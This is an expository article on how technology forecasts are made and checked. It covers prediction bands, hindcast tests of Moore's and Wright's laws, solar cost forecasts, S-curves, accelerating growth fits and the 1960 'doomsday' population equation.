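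Resampling single years also breaks up any tendency of good years to follow each other. Chatfield explains that this is why statisticians usually resample the errors of a fitted model, which should be close to independent, rather than the observations. But the band then depends more on the model being right. The bootstrap's main advantage, that it needs no assumption about how the shocks are distributed, matters least for long forecasts. Farmer and Lafond simulated random walks with unusually frequent extreme shocks and found that these increased forecast errors mostly at short horizons, since extreme years tend to average out over decades. A bootstrap also cannot produce a yearly shock larger than any in the record, which is a serious limit when the record has only five changes. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses bootstrap intervals for its estimates of how long a task such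 systems can complete.

Bootstrapping has also failed with S-curves. Chatfield reports that Meade and Islam tried three ways of drawing prediction intervals around growth curves and found the bootstrap intervals "far too narrow". He adds that it is not obvious how errors should behave around a curve that levels off. For example, an error of 20% may be common while a technology is spreading but impossible once almost everyone has it.

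Bayesian bands start from a prior, a probability distribution for the unknown parameters before the forecaster sees the data. The data narrow this distribution. For each simulated future, the computer draws a drift and a volatility from the narrowed distribution, so the bands include parameter error. For the random walk, a standard vague prior gives the same Student-t band as Farmer and Lafond's formula, so the Bayesian method changes the band mainly when the prior contains real information, for example from similar technologies.

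In long forecasts, priors that barely affect the estimates can have a large effect on the predictions, as Koop, Osiewalski and Steel show in *Bayesian Long-Run Prediction in Time Series Models*. With one prior that other researchers had proposed as a neutral choice, the forecast distribution had no mean or variance even one period ahead. Because a good fit to past data is a poor test of a prior, the forecaster should repeat the projection with other reasonable priors and see how far the edges of the band move.

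In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) use Bayesian methods with an S-curve that they tested on 120 mature technologies. They give a 90% probability that solar power will supply between 18 and 290 petawatt-hours a year in 2050, with a median forecast of about 85. The top of the range is 16 times the bottom, even though the curve must level off. The interval applies if solar power follows an S-curve like those of the 120 technologies, all of which lasted long enough to mature.

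Monte Carlo simulation means calculating with random draws, and both methods above can use it. In forecasting, the term often refers to models in which the forecaster also chooses the ranges for the inputs, as Sandberg did for the requirements of brain emulation. Such a model can combine quantities that have no common record, such as a budget and a scientific breakthrough. Its band reflects the chosen ranges, and Chatfield notes that ranges based on judgement are generally too narrow because people are overconfident. The forecaster must also decide which inputs move together. If costs and funding both depend on the same boom, drawing them independently produces too few futures in which both go well or both go badly. Running more scenarios smooths the edges of the band but doesn't correct narrow ranges or inputs wrongly treated as independent.

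### When the curve is wrong

All of these methods simulate or calculate errors around a curve the forecaster has already picked. If the real process follows a different curve, the band may surround the wrong forecast even if its width is right. Chatfield considers it illogical for analysts to search many models for the best fit and then calculate the interval as if they had known the model from the start. The search makes the fit look better than it is. In one case he cites, neural networks' errors were typically twice as large on new airline data as on the data used to fit them, and the gap was wider for the more complicated networks.

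Chatfield describes how the statistician David Draper assessed ten econometric models for forecasting the price of oil, using data up to 1980. Their forecasts for 1990 often differed widely, and none of the ten intervals contained the actual price. Draper estimated that uncertainty about the future within a chosen model, normally the only kind analysts report, made up only about 20% of the total variance. A band that covered the total variance would have been about 2.2 times as wide.

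Draper's remedy is Bayesian model averaging, which gives each plausible model a weight and draws projections from all of them. For a technology, a forecaster might combine a steady exponential, an S-curve and a curve with a change of slope. The resulting band is usually wider and reflects more of the uncertainty, but it still covers only the curves the forecaster thought to include. The weights can also be hard to justify when every curve fits the past about equally well.

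Bands from ordinary time-series models are too narrow. R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014) describes a test of exponential smoothing, a standard method that gives recent values more weight, in which intervals labelled 95% contained only 71% to 87% of the later values. The post attributes the gap to sources of uncertainty that the intervals leave out, including the parameter estimates, the choice of model and the possibility that the process behind the data will change. Chatfield advises using 80% or 90% intervals, because the far tails are the least reliable part of any band, and stating openly that the calculation assumes the future will be like the past.

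A change in the process is the hardest of these to include, and Clements and Hendry consider such breaks a main cause of forecast failure. If the fall in transistor costs slowed to half its historical rate right after the forecast, the expected cost twenty years later would be 148 times the central forecast, while the upper edge of the 95% band is at 15 times. If the chance of such a slowdown were one in ten, the band would contain the actual cost only about 86% of the time.

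## How accurate have such forecasts been?

One successful forecast is weak evidence for a method, because even a badly drawn error band will often contain the actual value. Testing a method requires many forecasts with known outcomes, including forgotten failures such as Stine's forecast of near-infinite speeds by 1982.

### Moore's forecasts of 1965 and 1975

The most famous successful forecast, Moore's in 1965, was based on very little data. The number of components on the most economical chip had roughly doubled every year since 1959 and had reached about 60. Moore extended this trend by ten years, longer than the record itself, and predicted 65,000 components in 1975. The densest memory chips of 1975 came within about a factor of two of that number, an error of about a year if the number doubles every year.

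In 1975 Moore predicted that growth would slow to a doubling every two years by about the end of the decade. Part of the earlier growth had come from packing components more cleverly, and he saw little empty space left to use. This revision mattered more than the original success. The largest processor of 2021 had a count of 58.2 billion. Annual doubling from 65,000 in 1975 would have reached that count in late 1994, 26 years early. Doubling every two years, starting at once, would have reached it in 2014, about seven years early. Some of the remaining error comes from switching from memory chips to processors, which had fewer transistors. The line through the processor record gives only about 9,000 for 1975.

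The later record is also not an independent test, because chip makers were partly working to the schedule Moore had published.

Other researchers have tested Moore's law by holding back the latest data. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend methods, describes two such tests. In the first, Zhang and colleagues fitted the law to processor transistor counts from 1970 to 2014. Their prediction intervals contained all the counts for 2014–2018, although that period covers only about two doublings. The second test used data from 1970–2000 to forecast 2016, and a model in which technologies affect each other's growth was more accurate than either Moore's law or an S-curve.

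### Six laws and 62 technologies

Hindcasting lets researchers test many forecasts without a long wait. They pick a past date, fit the trend only to data from before that date, and compare the forecast with what happened next.

Nagy and colleagues assembled the Performance Curve Database for such tests. They included every technology for which they could find at least ten consecutive years of cost and production data in a consistent unit. This gave them 62 records of 10 to 39 years, covering chemicals, computer hardware, energy and a few other products. They then compared six laws that predict cost from different information.

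| Law | Predicts cost from | Performance in the hindcasts |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Wright with a one-year lag | Cumulative production up to the previous year | Similar to Wright |
| Moore | Time | Close to Wright, slightly worse at long horizons |
| Goddard | Annual production | Worse at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Annual and cumulative production | Worse at long horizons |
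| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Excluded because of large, inconsistent errors |

The Nordhaus law, which uses both time and cumulative production, fitted past data well but forecast poorly, a sign of overfitting. Time and cumulative production usually rise together, so their effects are hard to separate in a short record.

For the other five laws, Nagy and colleagues analysed 37,745 forecast errors and found that the square root of the logarithmic error grew by about 0.025 for each extra year of forecasting. This means a typical forecast was wrong by about 10% after one year, by a factor of 1.5 after ten years and by a factor of nearly 3 after twenty.

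The choice of law made little difference to these errors. They varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws, with beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminium among the easiest to forecast. The particular technology's past behaviour is therefore the first thing to check when judging how far to trust a projection.

### Do the errors have the predicted size?

Farmer and Lafond tested whether their error formula gives the right error band for each of 53 technologies, mostly from the same database. For every possible starting year, they estimated the drift and volatility from the previous five yearly changes and forecast each later year, up to 20 years ahead. Using only five changes makes the forecasts poor, but it left enough data to test 6,391 of them.

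The raw errors are not comparable across technologies, because an error that is ordinary for hard disks would be enormous for milk. Farmer and Lafond therefore divided each error by the technology's estimated volatility and by the growth in error that the formula predicts for that horizon. If the formula is right, the rescaled errors for all technologies and horizons should follow the same Student's t-distribution.

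The forecast errors matched the formula's predicted distribution fairly closely, but only when the formula carried part of each year's shock over into the next. To judge the fit, Farmer and Lafond simulated 10,000 datasets that obeyed the formula exactly and measured how far each deviated from the predicted distribution by chance. With a carry-over fraction of 0.63, between 16% and 21% of the simulated datasets deviated more than the real one, depending on the measure of deviation, so the real data were consistent with the formula. With a fraction of 0.25, only about 0.1% to 1% deviated more. With no carry-over, the formula predicted mean squared errors about half as large as the actual ones.

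Some of this agreement is expected, because Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to match the size of these same errors. But this one value had to fit 20 horizons at once, and the shape of the distribution also had to be right. They point out that there might have been no suitable value.

The evidence is weaker for long forecasts. Costs tended to fall more slowly than predicted, and this bias was indistinguishable from chance only for forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Judging by the record lengths that Farmer and Lafond list, only nine technologies have records long enough to test any forecast 20 years ahead, and milk in the United States accounts for 45% of those forecasts. Farmer and Lafond found that giving each technology equal weight made no qualitative difference to their overall results, but nine technologies are still a small basis for judging 20-year forecasts.

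### Time or production?

Lafond and colleagues ran the same kind of test on Wright's law, using 51 of the 53 technologies. They left out DNA sequencing, which had no production data, and electric ranges, whose production had not grown. They gave Wright's law an advantage by assuming the forecaster knew future production exactly.

Even with that advantage, Wright's law did only slightly better than the law in time. Its lead was clearest at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. When one law's forecast was far off, the other's was usually off in the same direction and by a similar amount. The unexplained yearly variation was also similar under the two laws. For transistors it was 0.24 under the law in time and 0.23 under Wright's law, and for hard disks it was 0.31 and 0.36.

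By contrast, Lafond and colleagues note that Alberth (2008) found Wright's law vastly superior to an exponential trend in time, in a test that measured the forecast horizon in doublings of production instead of years. The two laws would be easier to tell apart in records where production grew unevenly, such as some from World War II. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, cite a study of that period which found that extra demand lowered costs. But even in that period, an exponential trend in time predicted costs about as well as Wright's law.

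Solar power may soon provide a clearer test. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that at current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all useful energy by around 2036, so their growth must slow before then. For 2050, they forecast a solar electricity cost of about $8 per megawatt-hour under the law in time and $12–15 under Wright's law with plausible growth in production. They consider this difference small compared with the uncertainty in either forecast.

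### The technologies left out

Farmer and Lafond's test used 53 technologies from an initial list of 66. Farmer and Lafond dropped the other 13 because the data did not show a statistically significant fall in cost. The 13 include crude oil, petrol, maize, gas pipelines and nuclear electricity.

Farmer and Lafond selected products by applying the significance test to each full record, including the later years that a forecaster would not have seen. A product whose cost fell for a decade and then climbed back could fail the test and drop out of the sample, although a forecaster at the end of that decade would have extended the falling trend. The hindcasts may therefore understate how often a promising trend ends.

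However, excluding these technologies does not necessarily make the method look more accurate, because flat prices can be easy to forecast. Refined cane sugar, one of the 13 technologies that Farmer and Lafond dropped, was among the most predictable products in the earlier test by Nagy and colleagues.

Farmer and Lafond say they were interested in technologies that are improving, so their error estimates apply to a technology only if its improvement is real and lasting. They repeated the analysis 10,000 times with a random half of the technologies removed, and the errors grew with the horizon in the same way, so the result doesn't depend on a few unusual products. The repetitions can't measure the effect of the original selection, because every random half comes from the same 53 technologies.

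Farmer and Lafond's argument about breaks in the trend is stronger. Several of the 53 records contain clear changes of pace, and the test counts the resulting errors. The error estimates therefore include some slowdowns and reversals, but only those mild enough for the technology to stay in the sample. They add that forecasts should improve with cleaner data than their mix of costs and prices. That may be true, but nobody has measured whether the improvement would outweigh the effect of selection.

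Lafond and colleagues also acknowledge that the database is not a representative sample. It consists of experience curves from published studies, and they know of no suitable database covering all products. A product that failed within a few years is unlikely to have a published ten-year cost record.

Most of the sample also comes from one industry. Farmer and Lafond classify 39 of their 53 technologies as chemicals, a group that includes metals such as aluminium. Much of the chemical data comes from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so those records end just before the oil shock of 1973 raised the price of many raw materials. Forecasting from 1972 onward would have been a much harder test than these hindcasts.

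### The solar forecast of 2013

Farmer and Lafond's solar forecast started from the 2013 price and gave a 5% chance that modules would be no cheaper in 2030. Prices for 2023 allow a first check. The median forecast for that year was $0.30 per watt in 2013 dollars, and their formula gives a 95% interval from about $0.07 to $1.30. Baumgärtner and Farmer report a typical module cost for 2023 of $260 per kilowatt in 2020 dollars, or about $0.23 per watt in 2013 dollars. The price had fallen by 72% in ten years, or about 12% a year. It was well inside the interval and roughly two and a half years ahead of the median forecast.

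Quartz reported that solar prices, which had been falling, rose slightly in early 2021, when polysilicon, the main raw material, became much more expensive.

The 5% outcome would now require the price to more than triple between 2023 and 2030. Restarted from the 2023 price with the same drift and volatility, the formula gives this a chance of at most about one in a thousand. This does not show that the original 5% was wrong, because an outcome with a 5% chance usually doesn't happen.

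The success is also weaker evidence than it looks because the 2023 interval is so wide, with a top about 18 times its bottom. A forecaster who expected no change in price, but drew an equally wide interval around the 2013 price of $0.82, would have given a range of $0.19 to $3.50, which also contains the actual price. The trend forecast was still much better, since its median missed by about 30%, while an unchanged price would have been three and a half times the actual price.

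Forecasts of the full cost of solar electricity are harder to check. Nagy and colleagues predicted that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents. In Baumgärtner and Farmer's data, the average across countries was 9.7 cents in 2022, which is higher than the forecast but within the range. The comparison is loose because this average is not specific to home systems and weights every country equally.

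The components of electricity costs may follow different trends. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that the cost of solar modules and the cost of installing and connecting them have both fallen by about 12% a year since 1990. Wind turbines have become cheaper by about 4% a year since 1980, but the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen. As turbines get cheaper, those other costs make up more of the total, so the total falls more slowly. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore forecast that the cost of wind power will be $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and will eventually level off at about $35. A straight line fitted to the total cost would miss this slowdown.

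### Trend lines against experts

A trend forecast with large errors may still be worth using if the alternatives are worse. One alternative is expert elicitation, which means asking experts for a best estimate and a range. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared such estimates with forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws. They started the forecasts at various past dates and checked them against actual costs in 2019. The two laws gave medians closer to the actual costs, and their ranges contained those costs more often. Even so, the experts' ranges for 2030 tended to be narrower than those from the laws.

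Meng and colleagues could include only six energy technologies in their comparison, because few have both cost records and past expert estimates. All the methods underestimated progress for almost all the technologies, whereas Farmer and Lafond's long-range hindcasts overestimated it. The direction of the bias seems to depend on the technologies and the period, so forecasters can't apply a simple correction.

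Experts may have social reasons for caution. Gambhir, an energy researcher, told Quartz that experts risk "getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in ten years. The 72% fall in module prices from 2013 to 2023 came close to that.

The large energy-system models that researchers use to study climate policy have also been too pessimistic about renewable costs. Baumgärtner and Farmer compared their own forecasts for 2040 with about 570 scenarios from 13 models, and about 85% of the solar scenarios had costs above their median forecast. Much of the difference came from outdated starting values. After they corrected these, their median agreed well with most scenarios, so the models' assumed rates of decline were not the main problem. *Clean technology cost projections* also describes many projections as still too pessimistic about solar power and batteries.

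These errors can affect policy. Way et al. (2022) used trend-based cost forecasts and found that a rapid switch to clean energy would probably save trillions of dollars compared with continuing to use fossil fuels, even without counting climate damage. Models that start with overly high solar costs make the same switch look more expensive.

Experts are still needed where there is no record to extend. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, notes that they are often the only source for emerging technologies. Asking them different questions may improve the results. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts how complex a technology's components were and how much they needed customising, then used learning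 rates from similar technologies to estimate future costs. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrating solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%.

Accuracy also depends on the type of question. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Whether an innovation will happen is still hard to predict. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that fewer than half of these forecasts turned out to be good and timely. Forecasts based on a cost trend largely avoid this problem because the technology already exists, but they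 can't predict a new technology that might replace it.

Baumgärtner and Farmer consider Moore's and Wright's laws the two best statistical methods found so far for forecasting average global costs, after tests on about 60 technologies. It is still unclear which of the two is better. Much of the evidence comes from a small network of researchers. Farmer co-wrote the studies of 2013, 2015, 2017 and 2026, and Lafond's *Forecasting technological progress* (2025) reviews a decade of work at his own institute, INET Oxford. Tests by other groups on other technologies would therefore be especially valuable. INET Oxford is planning a public data resource with Our World in Data that will cover clean energy and the performance and spread of AI.

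## Can a long record show whether growth is exponential, S-shaped or faster?

The hindcasts tested steady growth over horizons of up to 20 years. Over longer periods, the shape of the curve can matter more than the exact rate. Three shapes are common, and they differ in how the growth rate changes as performance P rises:

Exponential: growth rate = g

Logistic: growth rate = g · (1 − P/M)

Hyperbolic: growth rate = P/B

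On a logistic curve, the usual S-curve, the growth rate falls from g to zero as performance approaches the ceiling M. Under hyperbolic growth, the growth rate is a constant B times performance, so it rises as performance improves, and the curve reaches infinity on a finite date.

### Why would growth be exponential at all?

A straight line on a logarithmic chart needs some cause that keeps the percentage gain constant. One candidate is production, through the link between Wright's law and the law in time that Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. Take Wright's law for cost, and let cumulative production z grow at a log rate q:

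C = C₁ · (z/z₁)^(−α)

z = z₁ · e^(qt)

Substituting the second line into the first gives

C = C₁ · e^(−αqt)

The log of cost therefore falls by αq a year. This rate sets the slope of the line on the chart, so the line bends if either α or q changes.

Lafond and colleagues checked this identity by measuring all three quantities separately for 51 technologies. The table shows five of them, with log rates per year.

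| Technology | Wright exponent α | Growth of cumulative production q | α × q | Measured fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.849 | 58.2% | 49.4% | 49.8% |
| Solar modules | 0.380 | 31.8% | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| Primary aluminium | 0.206 | 9.2% | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| Laser diodes | 0.270 | 82.4% | 22.2% | 29.3% |
| Wind turbines | 0.071 | 35.7% | 2.5% | 3.8% |

The match is worst for laser diodes and wind turbines, whose production grew very unevenly. Part of the mismatch comes from the estimation method, which underestimates the exponent when production surges and cost declines happen in different years.

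Production grows unevenly in most industries, but cumulative production grows much more smoothly because each year adds only a small amount to a large total. For primary aluminium, the standard deviation of the growth rate was 26 percentage points for yearly output but only 4 for cumulative output. This smoothing helps explain why so many cost records look like straight lines when plotted against time.

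The line bends once production stops growing exponentially. If solar manufacturers held yearly output at its present level, cumulative production would rise by a fixed amount each year. With the figures in the table, it would reach 4.2 times its starting value after ten years, and cost would fall by 42%, compared with 70% if output had kept growing. By the tenth year, cost would be falling by less than 3% a year.

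The exponent matters even more to anyone paying for the production. *Patterns of technological evolution* (Farmer, 2009), a set of lecture slides for the Santa Fe Institute, includes an example, credited to Duke, of the investment a new technology needs before it can match the cost of coal. The amount depends on the progress ratio, 2^(−α). The last three columns of the table add an illustration in which the new technology starts at four times its rival's cost and its cumulative production doubles every 2.2 years, as that of solar modules did.

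| Progress ratio | Investment to match coal | Doublings to cut cost to a quarter | Growth in cumulative production | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | $30 billion | 4.8 | 28-fold | 11 years |
| 0.80 | $60 billion | 6.2 | 74-fold | 14 years |
| 0.85 | $300 billion | 8.5 | 370-fold | 19 years |

Raising the progress ratio from 0.75 to 0.85 multiplies the total cost by ten but doesn't quite double the wait, because the date depends on the number of doublings, while the cost grows exponentially with that number. Uncertainty this large is realistic, as Farmer also shows two fits for photovoltaics with progress ratios of 0.74 and 0.83. In the same illustration, these ratios would require 24 and 174 times the present cumulative production, respectively.

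Growth may also stay steady because research effort keeps rising. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated that keeping chip density doubling on schedule took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Over about 21 doublings, that works out to roughly 15% more researchers for each doubling than for the one before. If the number of researchers had stayed constant, each doubling would have taken about 15% longer than the last, and after five of them the doubling time would have been twice as long.

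The cost of a chip plant also rose, doubling every three years according to a 2004 estimate quoted in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011). Moore's law held partly because companies kept spending more to continue it, and the record of transistor counts does not show how long companies will keep doing so.

### How early can a forecaster see a ceiling?

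The logistic curve has the formula

P(t) = M / (1 + e^(−g(t − t₀)))

where t₀ is the date at which performance reaches half the ceiling. Long before that date, the curve is almost identical to the exponential M · e^(g(t − t₀)). Dividing the logistic curve by this early exponential gives

1 / (1 + e^(g(t − t₀))) = 1 − P/M

The percentage by which a logistic curve falls below its early exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. At 10% of the ceiling, the curve is 10% below the exponential.

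| Share of the ceiling reached | Gap below the early exponential | Delay, in early doubling times | Doublings left before the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.01 | 6.6 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.15 | 3.3 |
| 25% | 25% | 0.4 | 2 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 90% | 3.3 | 0.15 |

A 10% gap is hard to notice in a record that moves by 15% or 24% in an ordinary year, as solar and transistor costs do. It is even harder in practice because nobody knows the early exponential in advance. A forecaster fits a line to the whole record, so the line's slope changes to match most of the bend. If the record runs from 1% to 10% of the ceiling, the best straight line is never more than about 2% off the logistic curve. At 10% of the ceiling, the technology has only 3.3 doublings left.

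Fitting an S-curve instead does not solve the problem, because it adds another free parameter, the ceiling. The physicist Theodore Modis and Alain Debecker studied the ceiling's uncertainty using about 35,000 fits to simulated data. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994) reports with 90% confidence that the error in the ceiling is below 20% if the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%. A later essay, *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007), gives the confidence as 95%.

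By the time the record covers half the curve, performance is within one doubling of the ceiling, so the estimate of the ceiling becomes dependable only when little growth remains to forecast. Even a 20% error in that estimate can greatly change the forecast for a target near the ceiling. Suppose performance is at half the estimated ceiling, the early doubling time was five years, and the target is 90% of the estimated ceiling. The fitted curve reaches the target in 16 years. If the true ceiling is 20% higher than estimated, the wait is about ten years, and if it is 20% lower, the technology never reaches the target.

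The errors also tend to be underestimates. Modis, who by his own count had fitted between 15,000 and 20,000 logistic curves, warns that fitting programs are biased towards low ceilings, especially when the data are noisy. He compensates by trying several weightings of the data and keeping the fit with the highest ceiling, within reason. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. He replied to critics, correctly, that this was within the expected error. But his correction depends on the forecaster's judgement, which makes the method harder to test.

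The forecaster must also decide which quantity is levelling off. Modis fitted one S-curve to Microsoft's quarterly revenue and another to its cumulative revenue. The first implies that revenue rises to a plateau and stays there, while the second implies that it peaks and eventually shrinks to nothing. In 2007 he favoured the second and thought cumulative revenue might be halfway to its ceiling, which would have put yearly revenue near its peak. By 2025 yearly revenue was more than five times as high, before adjusting for inflation. Modis had allowed for an exception if Microsoft changed so much that it effectively became a different species. A move into cloud computing might count as such a change, but the exception makes the forecast hard to refute.

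Forecasts of an epidemic can be checked sooner. *Estimation of COVID-19 spread curves integrating global data and borrowing information* tried to improve early forecasts by combining data from many countries. Its fit put the final number of infections in the United States at 1.76 million, with 90% of them occurring by 30 May 2020. The country went on to report more than 100 million. The paper cautions that predictions from the early stages of an epidemic are often futile. The first wave did slow down, but other waves followed, and a single S-curve can't represent them.

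### One S-curve after another

New technologies can follow one another, like the successive kinds of vehicle in Stine's speed curve. A curve drawn along the top of the whole series, called the envelope, may keep rising exponentially even though every technology under it levels off.

The envelope of successive technologies can flatten too, and particle accelerators are the classic case. According to *Big and Small* (2010), their energy grew by a factor of 10¹⁰ in the 60 years after 1930, as one kind of machine replaced another. That is 33 doublings, or one every 1.8 years. At that rate, energy would have grown by another factor of a million between 1990 and 2026. But the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful accelerator ever built, exceeds the 1990 record-holder by a factor of less than a hundred, by any measure of energy.

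If each new technology raises the ceiling k-fold and a new one arrives every D years, the doubling time of the envelope is

h = D / log₂ k

This number depends on how often new technologies arrive and how much better they are. The growth rate within any one technology doesn't appear in it. Modis suggests that the best time to change is when the new process is 3% complete and the old one about 90%. If the technologies follow logistic curves with the same early growth rate, this timing puts them 8.2 early doubling times apart. If each ceiling is also ten times the last, the envelope takes about two and a half times as long to double as each technology does in its early years. Forecast dates will therefore be too early if they rely on the rate from those early years, and too late if they rely on the rate near a ceiling.

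Ray Kurzweil built his forecasts of computing on such an envelope. He counted five kinds of hardware since about 1900, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, and argued that pressure to find a successor grows as each approaches its limit. An investor's blog post, *transcending moores law* (2009), defends the same view and points out that neither the Great Depression nor the world wars made a lasting difference to the trend. Kurzweil also argued that the envelope's growth rate was itself growing exponentially, which would make the curve a double exponential.

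*The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2006) had attacked Kurzweil's conclusions, starting from the same observation about successive technologies. It notes that a large S-curve can consist of a cascade of smaller ones, so a run of successful replacements may be just the steep part of a larger curve with its own ceiling. Kurzweil would reply that computing has found a successor every time so far. Five successes are some evidence for a sixth, but not for its date or ceiling. Modis's view doesn't give a date for a slowdown either, because nobody can yet estimate the larger curve's ceiling. The two disagree about whether a better technology is coming, and engineers who know the candidates can judge that better than someone extrapolating a curve.

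### Has computing grown faster than exponentially?

Kurzweil's claim of rising growth rates has some support in the data. Nagy and colleagues (2011) reanalysed six of Koh and Magee's records for information technology. The records cover storage, bandwidth and calculation speed, each measured both in absolute terms and per dollar, and five of the six start in the nineteenth century. Koh and Magee had assumed a constant growth rate and independent errors in their fits, but a check of the errors contradicted both assumptions.

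The 2011 study replaced the straight line with a more flexible curve:

y(t) = (1 + λ(a + bt))^(1/λ)

As λ approaches zero, this becomes an ordinary exponential. Growth is slower than exponential if λ is positive and faster if λ is negative. The doubling time implied by the current growth rate changes by λ · ln 2 years every year. With λ = −0.1, for example, it shrinks by about 25 days a year, so a technology that starts with a doubling time of two years would reach a doubling time of zero, and infinite performance, after 29 years.

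All six estimates of λ were negative and statistically significant, even after the researchers allowed for correlated errors in nearby years. Constant exponential growth therefore does not describe these records as a whole. But the dates of infinite performance had such large errors that the researchers considered them useless for timing.

The study also fitted Kurzweil's double exponential and a line with one bend, the kind of break that Nordhaus found in his own computing series around World War II. To compare the curves, Nagy and colleagues used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters:

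BIC = k · ln(n) − 2 · ln(L)

Here k is the number of parameters, n the number of data points and L the likelihood, a measure of how probable the data are under the fitted curve. Lower scores are better. With 30 points, an extra parameter lowers the score only if it makes the data at least 5.5 times as probable.

The bent line had the best score in five of the six records, and the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four. The differences were too small to show which curve is right, and only the plain exponential could be clearly ruled out.

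Curves that fit the same past data can give very different forecasts. The technology with λ = −0.1 and a current doubling time of two years improves 70-fold in the next ten years, compared with 32-fold under a plain exponential. Over 20 years, it improves about 135,000-fold, compared with 1,024-fold. The bent line has the same past acceleration but is an ordinary exponential from the bend onwards, so it gives the lower forecast.

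Acceleration over a century is thus weak evidence of acceleration next year. Coyle and Hampton found that computing costs later fell more slowly on several benchmarks, which fits none of the accelerating curves. Nagy and colleagues had warned that fits to past data are unreliable for forecasting. They disliked the bent line because, if a record can have one bend, nothing rules out another.

They also suggest why all three shapes might occur. Suppose an innovation needs many separate advances and becomes possible only when the last of them is complete. If the advances are roughly independent, statistical theory allows three kinds of distribution for the date of the last one. Under their assumptions about cost, these lead to exponential, slower and faster improvement respectively. In the faster case, every advance is certain to be complete by some final date. A forecaster would need to know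 which distribution applies before using this argument.

### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

The best-known hyperbolic forecast concerned people, not machines. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in *Science* with the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the previous two thousand years. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) gives the result as

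N(t) = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that the population doubles roughly each time the remaining time halves. The reasoning behind it was that people who communicate can cooperate, so that a larger population copes better with its environment and grows faster. If the growth rate is proportional to population, then

dN/dt = N²/B

and the solution is N = B/(t_s − t), where t_s is the date at which population becomes infinite.

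The exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. Von Foerster's paper gave the date a margin of error of five and a half years either way. On the predicted day, the world had a little over 8 billion people.

The formula was close to the real population for a long time, giving about 2.8 billion for 1960 and 5.6 billion for 1993. It put the next doubling, to about 11 billion, in 2010, when the world had about 7 billion people. For the middle of 2023 it gives 54 billion, nearly seven times the true figure.

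Accounts differ about when the forecast failed. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* says that the divergence was evident from the late 1970s, while the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that accuracy began to falter around 1993. The growth rate may explain the difference. In 1975 there were about 4.1 billion people, half a billion more than the formula gave. Growth then slowed, and the formula's figure caught up with the real population in the early 1990s. By then the formula implied growth of 3% a year, about twice the true rate, so a check on the population level alone would have missed that the forecast was about to fail.

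Later researchers moved the date at which the fitted curve reaches infinity, without new theory. *Hominid evolution* (2010) fits a hyperbola to data from before 2000 and gets about 2040. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) gets 2030 from data for 1700 to 2000. It also reports that Johansen and Sornette tried dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 and got exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. A later date with a larger exponent fits almost as well as an earlier date with a smaller one, so the record cannot determine both.

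The choice of period matters far more. Yakovenko finds that a related accelerating curve fits the population from 10,000 BCE to 1700, but that curve reaches infinity in the year 3130. A change around 1700, which he thinks was the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, brought the date forward by 1,100 years. Nobody could have predicted that change from the earlier record.

After 2000 the data also depart from the hyperbola. Yakovenko replaces it with a curve that peaks in 2030 at 8.23 billion. The United Nations' 2024 projection, which is built from births and deaths instead of a curve for the total population, peaks at 10.3 billion in the 2080s. The choice of what replaces a failed curve can therefore move the forecast date by half a century.

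According to Cohen, the formula failed because it did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026), Luis Rocha, who knew von Foerster, argues that this was the point of the joke. On his reading, von Foerster wanted to show that a trend cannot continue unchanged in a system that regulates itself, and he wanted people to limit population growth before scarcity limited it. The 1960 paper supports this reading by discussing ways to hold the population steady, but it also treats the curve as a serious description of the previous two thousand years.

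### How much data would separate the curves?

Simple charts can help distinguish these kinds of growth. An exponential becomes a straight line on a logarithmic axis. A hyperbola becomes a straight line when the reciprocal, 1/N, is plotted, and the line reaches zero at the date when the hyperbola goes to infinity. Yakovenko plots population this way, and the departure from the hyperbola after 2000 is easy to see because the points turn away from zero. Plotting the growth rate against the level of performance should give a flat line for an exponential, a falling line for a logistic curve and a rising line for a hyperbola.

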